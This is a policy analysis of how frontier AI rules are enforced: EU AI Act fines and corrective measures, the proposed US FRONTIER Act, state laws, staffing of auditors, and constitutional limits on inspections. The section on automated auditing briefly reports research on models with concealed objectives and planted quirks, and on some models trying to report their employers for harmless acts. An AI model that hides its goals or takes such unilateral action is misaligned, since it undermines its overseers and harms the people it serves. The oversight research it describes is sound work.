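Suppose an auditor discovers that a short string of text switches off the filter meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The consequences would be very different under EU law and under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

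### The EU: requests backed by fines

In the EU, the finding might come from an expert the European Commission appointed to evaluate the model. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with general duties such as keeping technical documentation, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mitigation is the obvious choice for a faulty filter.

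The Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. News reports or a developer's written answers would not be enough. The article does not attach this condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is much harsher. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why nothing milder would work.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to repair the filter, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action. It can reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks its commitment or if the decision to close them relied on false information.

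A developer can be fined for ignoring a request from the Commission, so it has some procedural rights before the Commission makes it. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model developers the rights that companies have under the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

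If the danger is urgent, the European Commission can order interim measures under its implementing regulation of July 2026, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of a breach, and the regulation sets no limit on how long the measures last. This power looks more open to challenge than the power to demand model weights, because neither the Act's article on corrective measures nor its article on fines mentions interim orders. A developer could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create the power to issue them.

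### The size of an EU fine

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules for general-purpose AI models, give misleading answers, refuse access for an evaluation or ignore a request for corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with turnover of €200 million:

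0.03 × €200 million = €6 million

This is below €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The actual fine could be far lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the developer made.

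Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", but it sets no rate for them and no rule on when they apply. If the larger developer earned more than €600 million by refusing to withdraw its model, it could pay the maximum fine and still profit, unless the Commission fined it again.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can read the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, but normally only named outside lawyers and experts can read the full file. In the example, the file might contain a rival's notes on a similar attack, which the developer's own engineers could not see even if they were best able to spot a mistake.

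The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. The developer can appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### An inadequate safeguard under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the finding about a very large developer would probably come from its independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would report the faulty filter and recommend a correction. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included the IVO's opinion.

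But the bill does not directly require the developer to repair the filter. The penalties in this part cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the government, but not a failure to reach an acceptable level of risk. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might require the repair, though it is unclear whether the penalties would apply to a developer that broke them.

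A compliance audit could have more serious consequences. If the developer had promised in its safety framework to test the filter every month and had not done so, it would have broken the law. It would owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. The bill therefore penalises developers more readily for breaking a promise than for having a dangerously weak safeguard. Congress could fix this by penalising a developer that fails to make an IVO's correction without a reason the Under Secretary accepts.

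### Emergency orders

If the IVO refers the faulty filter as an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order. The Secretary may also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The latest dates would be:

- **11 March:** the developer's deadline to apply for an expedited hearing.
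- **10 April:** the Secretary's deadline to decide, if the developer applied on the last day.
- **15 April:** the provisional order lapses after 45 days unless a final order has replaced it.
- **13 July:** a final order issued on 14 April lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order can suspend the whole model or only some uses, such as its hacking tools, and must state the conditions for lifting the suspension. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer cannot avoid it by making small changes and releasing the model under another name.

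At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate", however, and the Secretary makes the final decision. To renew a final order, the Secretary needs a new finding based on current facts, so the original test result would not be enough if the developer has since repaired the filter.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The district court must set a schedule within ten days. It can overturn the order only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

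Before then, the developer can go to court only with a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might lose 45 days of sales and never get ordinary court review. That is acceptable in a real emergency, but the bill defines an emergency too loosely. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of certain disasters. Read literally, this would cover a risk that exists today even if no disaster is near. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly, but writing the stricter meaning into the bill would be safer.

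Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, so the developer could not pay a single fine and carry on. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost $600 million after 60 days. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent officials from citing such a risk to justify another letter like the June one to Anthropic. An official could still try to avoid the rule by calling the danger something else, such as an ordinary export control problem.

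### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

State penalties are much smaller. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets California's, and *Section 1427* (New York State Senate) sets New York's. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes those in Illinois.

| Law | Maximum ordinary penalty | Who can sue |
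|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General, or a state Attorney General who opts in |

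All three states penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, so the missed monthly tests could lead to a fine in any of them. In Illinois, the yearly audit might reveal the breach, and skipping the audit is itself a violation, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California and New York require no audit, so officials there would have to learn of the missed tests another way.

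A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state's law specifies whether each day of a breach counts as a new violation. Bad publicity and the threat of stricter laws probably deter large developers more than fines of this size do.

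### What the public and officials can read

Publishing the string that disables the filter would help attackers until the developer fixed the filter, and perhaps afterwards if the string also worked on a rival's model. Keeping the whole finding secret would leave customers relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both compromise by having the developer publish a redacted report. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The FRONTIER Act also allows redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover nearly everything in a report about safeguards. The developer makes the redactions itself and has an obvious reason to remove embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones.

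Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, state officials receive only the redacted report, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides an attack method or evidence of a violation. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because the act exempts any that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. But the audit clause gives officials no right to demand one.

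The FRONTIER Act gives officials more:

- For the yearly compliance audit, the Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. The US Attorney General is entitled only to the redacted report.
- For an IVO's assessment, the Under Secretary gets the full report, and the US Attorney General can ask to see it.

If federal officials or a participating state Attorney General think a redaction in an IVO's report is too broad, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for the yearly audit report, and it gives journalists and outside researchers no right to ask for a review of either report. It also exempts IVO reports from federal freedom-of-information requests.

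In the EU, neither the article on corrective measures nor the article on fines requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. Companies can mark material as confidential. The Commission can still disclose it if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but must first give the company at least a week to object. Officials therefore make the final decision, which is better than leaving it to the company under investigation.

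Ziosi and co-authors describe California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but heavily redacted reports would provide little of it. A better rule would require developers to publish the verdict, how serious the flaw was, how long it lasted and whether it has been repaired. They could withhold instructions for exploiting the flaw, then publish more detail after a fixed delay. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often similarly give the maker about 90 days to fix the problem before they publish.

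### Whether a federal agency can fine without a jury

A developer might object that a federal agency cannot fine it without a jury trial, a right the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own in-house proceedings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court relied mainly on the fact that the fines were meant to punish, and also noted that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

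A fine for lying about a safety filter would be vulnerable to the same argument. An agency could more easily defend a fine for a missing audit, which has no obvious common-law equivalent. The Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases involving "public rights", such as immigration and customs disputes, without juries, but the limits of that exception are unclear. It agreed in 2026 to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which raises the issue directly.

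Some lower courts have extended *Jarkesy* well beyond fines. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* describes a ruling that threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against a tax company that had advertised its service as "free". The article criticises several of these rulings, but its author works for a group that filed a brief supporting the regulator in the next major case.

In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 on 4 June 2026 to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) process for issuing penalties, because the penalties were not binding. The FCC had penalized phone companies for mishandling customers' location data, including about $57 million against AT&T. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case to a jury, which does not have to defer to the FCC's findings. Until then, no interest builds up, and the FCC cannot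 use the unpaid penalty against the company. The Court compared the FCC's order to a letter giving someone permission to sue, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties avoid the *Jarkesy* problem more simply. The agency does not issue fines itself. The US or a state Attorney General has to sue for them in court, where the developer can ask for a jury. The three state laws also rely on the courts to impose penalties, although the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts.

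Emergency orders are harder to defend. Judges have long issued orders similar to a suspension, which is not a fine, without juries. But if the government sues a developer for breaching a final order, the bill forbids the court to re-examine whether the order was valid. A jury could decide whether the developer disobeyed, but not whether the model was dangerous. In the AT&T case, by contrast, the FCC's findings would have had no effect at trial. The government could reply that the fine is for disobedience and that the developer already had a chance to challenge the order. That reply is probably good enough, but the earlier challenge is heard without a jury, by a court that defers to the Secretary. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the court examine the facts afresh before it imposes a fine and requiring the developer to obey the order in the meantime.

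When fines have to go through the courts, the Justice Department may decline to sue even after an agency has found a violation, because it has its own priorities and limited resources, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could let an agency bring its own cases, which would preserve the right to a jury without letting another department block enforcement. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by letting state Attorneys General sue over ordinary violations. But only the US Attorney General can sue over a breach of an emergency order, so enforcement against the most dangerous violations would depend on one official's willingness to act.

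## Staff, money and enforcement at scale

Even a regulator with strong powers and large fines needs staff to find violations. Stein and colleagues studied nine industries and recommended splitting AI audits between public bodies and private firms. They also estimated how many officials the public share would require.

### How many auditors a government would need

By one count, US regulators have about 1,800 officials doing audit work in aviation, 1,200 in medical devices and 40 in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The count was 30 or fewer in industries where private auditors do most of the work, such as company accounts and radio devices.

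To apply these numbers to AI, they divided each count by the industry's US revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, an estimate of the US generative AI industry in 2024. For aviation, with 1,822 officials and revenue of $63 billion:

1,822 ÷ 63 ≈ 28.9 officials per $1 billion

28.9 × 25 ≈ 723 officials

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an industry ten times as large.

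| Industry used as the model | Officials per $1 billion | AI industry of $25 billion | AI industry of $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 28.92 | 723 | 7,230 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 164 | 1,635 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 66.67 | 1,667 | 16,668 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditors if AI turns out to be about as risky and concentrated as these industries. The AI industry is now far larger than $25 billion, and the last column shows how the method's estimate changes as revenue grows. If six developers earn ten times as much from the same number of models, the estimated number of officials also rises tenfold, although there is no more to audit. Stein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits.

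The counts are also rougher than they look. For aviation, the team took the staff of two Federal Aviation Administration divisions and divided them evenly among the duties listed in a budget document. The nuclear rate is high partly because the team divided the number of officials by spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, which it put at only $0.36 billion, rather than by what the plants earn. The published rate of 66.67 officials per $1 billion also doesn't match the appendix, which lists 36 officials and so implies a rate of 100.

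The low figure for company accounts is misleading too. It covers only two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle appointments and budgets for the board that oversees audit firms, and leaves out the board's own staff, who do the overseeing. A government that licenses private AI auditors should therefore expect to need many more than two people to supervise them.

Counting audits is a better method, and the same study contains the material for it. The team asked 11 specialists from AI laboratories, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to audit one advanced model, or one major update, within one to three years if the risks were high. Their answers included these ranges:

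- 10 to 100 people for a month of hostile testing by experts in weapons and other dangers;
- another 10 to 100 for a month of tests that try to draw out hidden abilities;
- 10 to 100 for a month on how people use the model, and as many again on its effects on society;
- 3 to 20 for a month to judge the results.

Including documentation, benchmarks and project management, the total is 47 to 429 person-months per model. If six developers each released four such models or updates a year, the work would require roughly 94 to 858 full-time staff. The true range is probably narrower, because the estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. This calculation supports the figure of "hundreds" better than the revenue calculation does, and its result changes with the number of models. The total covers all auditors, some of whom could work for private firms.

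### What the agencies have now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over models but a small team to use them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers were about to take effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported slightly higher figures from the Commission, with more than 40 of the office's 140-plus staff in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

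Thirty-six people can supply 432 person-months of work a year. By the specialists' estimates, that is enough to test about nine models if each takes the least work estimated, or one if it takes the most, assuming the staff do no other work. The unit also has to read safety frameworks, send requests for information and assess the replies. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the office further duties over AI systems that developers build on their own models.

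On 31 July the EU announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Two months later the safety unit still had about 40 people, according to a New York Times count summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

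The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger team than the EU AI Office but no power to compel access. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million (about $135 million), more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The AI Office can compel access to far more than its team could test.

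In the US, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a testing body can do useful work without the thousands of staff in the table. Its budget has been modest, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. CAISI lost its leader in November 2026 as it was moving closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). Vacancies matter more in a small body, and closeness to the White House makes it harder to convince a developer or a foreign government that a test result is purely technical.

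The EU's member states must supervise most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or exams. A state may need more than one authority, since a separate one may be responsible for systems used by banks or the police (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Each state had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for this work, an easy step compared with hiring inspectors who can test a credit-scoring model. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

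Staff shortages also make regulators depend on what companies tell them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has tried, without a strong inspectorate, to require audits of thousands of companies. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias within the year before the employer uses it, mainly by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

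For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, has misread the rule or is ignoring it. The researchers called this "null compliance". If the law required every employer to state publicly whether it used a covered tool, and to explain any exemption it claimed, inspectors could at least look for false statements.

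*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so the department would probably receive few complaints even if violations were common. Complaining was also difficult, as three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department.

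The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department lacked technical expertise and had not consulted the city's technology office, which had some.

Frontier AI is easier to police in one respect, because a regulator can list the developers and check each one. The EU's high-risk rules pose a problem much closer to New York's, because they apply to a large number of companies, many of which will assess their own systems and decide whether the rules cover them.

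### What a fine is worth before anyone is caught

The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the chance of an audit, multiplied by the chance that the audit catches the violation, multiplied by the fine. If a regulator audits 1 firm in 20, its audits catch 60% of violations and the fine is $10 million:

0.05 × 0.6 × $10 million = $0.3 million

A firm that cares only about money would be much better off skipping a safety test if doing so saved it $2 million. The legislature would have to raise the fine to about $67 million to remove that gain through the fine alone.

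The example's 60% detection rate is generous. If all 17 potential cases in New York were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the expected penalty in the example falls to roughly $29,000. New York's actual fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so if the department detected the violations, a year without an audit could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000.

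Better targeting raises deterrence without more staff. Suppose a regulator can audit five of 100 firms a year. Ten of the firms are high-risk because they have had recent incidents, warnings from employees or unexplained changes to their safety rules. Half of these ten are breaking the law, compared with 5% of the others. The regulator could choose all five firms at random, or pick four from the high-risk group and one from the rest.

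| | Five audits at random | Four high-risk, one other |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a high-risk firm is audited | 5% | 40% |
| Expected penalty for a high-risk violator | $0.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Chance that another firm is audited | 5% | 1.1% |
| Expected penalty for another violator | $0.3 million | $0.07 million |
| Violations caught per year, on average | 0.29 | 1.23 |

Targeting catches more than four times as many violations, and the firms most likely to break the rules to save $2 million can now expect to lose money by doing so. But the other 90 firms have even less reason to fear being caught, and some may start to comply less carefully. Firms will also try to look low-risk, for example by discouraging staff from reporting incidents. The regulator should therefore keep some audits random, which also lets it check whether it is right about which firms are risky.

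When the law requires a yearly audit of every large developer, as in Illinois, the chance of an audit in the formula becomes 1 and targeting matters much less. The weak points are the quality of the audit and the size of the fine. With the same 60% detection rate, the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation gives an expected penalty of $0.6 million, which is still less than the firm saves. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would give an expected penalty of $54 million for a violation that lasted 90 days.

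These sums leave out bad publicity and lawsuits, though bad publicity matters less to a firm that few people have heard of.

### Who pays for the auditors

A public body of 300 people at $400,000 each, including computing and overheads, would cost $120 million a year. That is about 0.05% of revenue for an industry that takes in $250 billion. The industry could easily afford it, so the choice of funding source depends mostly on how each would affect the auditors' independence.

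Funding the agency through general taxes means it takes no money directly from developers. But politicians then control its budget, and they may cut it after an unwelcome finding or because they lose interest. The public also has to pay for overseeing a risk that a few companies create.

**An industry levy** makes the companies pay without letting any of them bargain over a particular audit. US public companies support the board that oversees their auditors through a compulsory fee based on their market value. The details of a levy can still weaken it:

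- The EU charges the largest online platforms for their supervision but caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can spend heavily and lose money for years while building very capable models, so a levy based on revenue or training compute would work better.
- US medical device makers pay user fees that Congress renews every five years, after the regulator has negotiated targets for review times with the industry. This produces faster reviews, and it gives the companies a regular opportunity to press for them.

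The government can charge audited firms according to the work involved, as the US nuclear regulator does when it bills plants by the hour for inspections. This gives developers a useful incentive to keep tidy records, because they then pay less. But a thorough inspector costs the firm more than a hasty one and will hear complaints about it. The risk that this pressure makes inspectors less thorough is modest as long as the firm cannot choose its inspector, unlike in Gujarat, where factories both picked and paid their auditors.

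A sensible way to spread the cost would be to fund the permanent staff with a levy and charge by the hour for unusually long investigations. Some tax money would still be useful for research on new tests, which benefits everyone. Fines should go to the general treasury, because an agency that depends on them for funding has a reason to find violations that didn't occur.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

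An agency with money to hire may still struggle to recruit. The AI Office's job postings in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, according to Transformer. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

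EU rules further limit who can be hired. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

Low pay also threatens auditors' independence, because it makes a later job at a developer more tempting. A cooling-off period reduces the temptation but makes the post less attractive to someone who could join a developer today. Higher pay helps with both independence and recruitment. An extra $200,000 a year for each of 100 specialists would cost $20 million a year, or a little over $3 million per developer if six developers shared the cost equally.

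Regulators often have to recruit from developers, because that is where people learn how frontier models work. Both the AI Office and the UK institute have hired former Google or Google DeepMind staff. These hires know where a company is likely to hide its problems, but they may also share its assumptions or have friends there. Keeping them off audits of their former employer for a few years loses less expertise than refusing to hire them. Seconding a developer's current employees to the regulator would be much riskier, because their careers would still depend on the firm.

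### Letting AI do some of the auditing

If software could do most of the testing, the shortage of people would matter less. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, tried this at Anthropic. They had an AI agent investigate a model with a concealed objective that three of four human teams had found earlier. The agent could question the model and examine its internals and training data. Working alone, it found the objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations.

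Another of their agents held hundreds of short conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted quirks. Automation has its clearest advantage in this kind of broad testing. Petri, a free testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the users and another to score the conversations. Its developers ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models, which would have taken a human team far longer.

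They also found results that needed a person to interpret. Some models tried to report their employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A tool that counts attempts to report wrongdoing can't by itself show whether a model has good judgement. These experiments are more than a year old and models have improved a lot since, so today's agents would probably do better. But the researchers knew what flaws they had planted, and a real model's flaws may be stranger.

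Automation looks most useful for deciding what people should read. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test transcripts initially found three break-ins. A program that caught all three and wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000 would leave about 144 for people to check, a few days' work for a small team. If it wrongly flagged one in 20, they would have more than 7,000 to check. Neither program would find break-ins in transcripts the search left out.

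Automated audits also need a model to run them, and the best models belong to the companies under audit. A developer's own model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, and the developer could train it, deliberately or not, to be lenient. A regulator should run at least two auditing models from different developers on machines it controls, and have people investigate when the results differ.

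It can also measure how good they are by planting known flaws in test models, as these researchers did, and counting how many each auditor finds. The same test would work on human auditors and licensed firms. It would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's backchecks and replace the assumed 60% in the deterrence calculation with a measured rate, at least for the kinds of flaw that someone has thought to plant.

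## Constitutional rights that US audits must respect

Even a US agency with enough staff and good tests could lose its audit powers in court, where developers can raise three main constitutional objections. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, the Fifth forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the First limits laws that make companies speak. All three bind the states as well as the federal government.

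### When an inspector needs a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an electrical and plumbing business whose manager had refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector past the customer area into the areas where employees worked. The inspector had no warrant and was not following up on a complaint. According to *Johnson v. Smith* (Hartz, 2024), a federal appeals court decision, the justices objected that the law gave inspectors in the field almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

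Under the ruling, inspectors can still enter fairly easily by getting an administrative warrant from a judge. They need to show only that a neutral plan selected the premises, for example because a set time had passed since the last visit, and not that they have any reason to suspect the business. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. An AI regulator that picked some developers at random each year under a published plan could therefore get a warrant for each of them. In an emergency, it might not need one.

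Nobody in *Barlow's* disputed that the inspector could stand in the customer area. Similarly, an official who opens an ordinary account and tests a public chatbot is probably not conducting a search. The Fourth Amendment matters once the official wants something the public can't see, such as logs, source code or weights.

The Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a car junkyard whose owner had neither the required licence nor the required records. They copied the identification numbers of vehicles and parts, and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that people who enter a closely regulated trade know that inspectors will come and so can expect less privacy. Even in these industries, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

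- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute limits inspectors enough to serve as a substitute for a warrant, for example by fixing when they may come and what they may examine.

The Supreme Court has applied the exception for closely regulated industries to only four: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to add hotels. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated, because many other businesses also face licensing, tax and hygiene rules. It also held that an owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the officer's demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

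### Whether AI development is closely regulated

In *Johnson v. Smith*, a case about a Kansas law on kennels that board or train dogs, the appeals court drew four factors from these cases: the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. The table compares those kennels and *Burger*'s junkyards with frontier AI.

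| Factor | Car junkyards | Kansas kennels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections without a warrant | At least 140 years, for junk shops generally | About 34 years | None |
| Rules for the industry | Licence, detailed vehicle records, criminal penalties | Detailed rules on housing, cleaning, feeding and care | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports; a yearly audit in Illinois |
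| Similar laws elsewhere | 38 similar state laws | Nine states with surprise inspections | Three states with frontier laws, none providing for surprise inspections |
| Danger to the public | A major market for stolen cars | Not inherently dangerous | Potentially catastrophic |
| Closely regulated? | Yes | No | Undecided |

Frontier AI does worse than the kennels on the first three factors and much better on the fourth. An industry's danger can make up for its short history. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd if a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. A state could argue that frontier AI is also such an industry, and the 2026 break-ins would be good evidence.

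But AI developers, unlike nuclear plants, do not operate under a dense set of federal rules. Courts also disagree about how much weight to give danger. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, and the Eighth Circuit seems to treat it as a requirement, but none of them treats it as sufficient. Under current law, a court would probably say that frontier AI is not closely regulated.

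A legislature can't easily make an industry "closely regulated" just by passing an inspection law. In *Patel* the Court remarked that Los Angeles "wisely refrains" from arguing that its inspection rule made hotels closely regulated. If a rule could do that, every inspection law would justify itself. The Third Circuit has also doubted that the government can reduce an industry's privacy simply by ordering inspections, particularly when the industry long predates the order.

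The rest of a new statute can still count toward treating AI development as a closely regulated industry. If Congress required licences for frontier training, set technical rules for test environments and specified which logs to keep, developers would have more reason to expect inspectors. *Burger* offers some support, since New York's junkyard law was less than ten years old at the time. But that law regulated a new branch of a very old trade, and nothing comparable exists for software.

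A statute's definition of the industry also matters. The Fifth Circuit struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry a tracking device, because the government had justified it with facts about commercial fishing in general. If a law allowed surprise inspections of "AI companies," a firm whose only product sorts photographs could raise the same objection. Limiting the law to developers of frontier models would tie the inspections to the danger meant to justify them.

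Even if frontier AI counted as a closely regulated industry, a warrantless inspection would still have to be necessary. A regulator has a better case for this than the Kansas kennel inspectors did, because an engineer can switch a safety filter back on in seconds, while a kennel can't repair a leaking roof in half an hour. A court would still ask why a warrant issued without notice to the company would not be enough, and the regulator might struggle to answer.

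### Consent as a condition of a licence

A law could try to avoid the warrant problem by making every developer agree to inspections when it registers. Kansas tried this with kennels. Its law "conclusively" deemed anyone who accepted a licence to consent to unannounced inspections, and licensees could lose their licence for refusing one.

Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs at a rural homestead, sued in 2022. The trial court dismissed the case, but in June 2024 the appeals court revived the Fourth Amendment claims. After a trial, a federal judge ruled for Johnson on 11 June 2025 (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, reproduced by animallaw.info). The judge held that kennels were not a closely regulated industry and that Kansas could not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence they needed for their work.

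Two facts badly weakened Kansas's case. The state had been able to apply for administrative warrants since 2012 but had never used one for a routine inspection, even though an officer there could sometimes get a search warrant within 15 minutes. The state attorney general's office had also opposed regulating boarding kennels because it saw no need. A legislature planning AI inspections should collect evidence of the danger, and of why slower methods fail, before it passes the law.

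The judge permanently barred routine surprise inspections of these kennels without a warrant. The state agriculture department said it respected the decision and was abiding by the injunction, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*. The trial ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a developer of frontier models would be a less sympathetic plaintiff than a dog trainer. The injunction also still lets Kansas inspect a kennel before licensing it, after a complaint, with a warrant, or with real consent.

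An AI law could keep the same powers. It could, for instance, require a security inspection as part of the application to train a frontier model and allow another after a serious incident. Both would be easier to defend than a clause that lets officials inspect whenever they choose.

### A demand the developer can contest first

Most audits don't need surprise. An auditor who wants six months of test logs can ask for them in writing, and *Patel* shows how to make the request enforceable:

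1. The agency serves a written demand that identifies the records or access it wants and explains how they relate to the audit.
2. The developer must preserve the evidence from that moment. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that officers could guard a hotel's register while a judge considered an objection.
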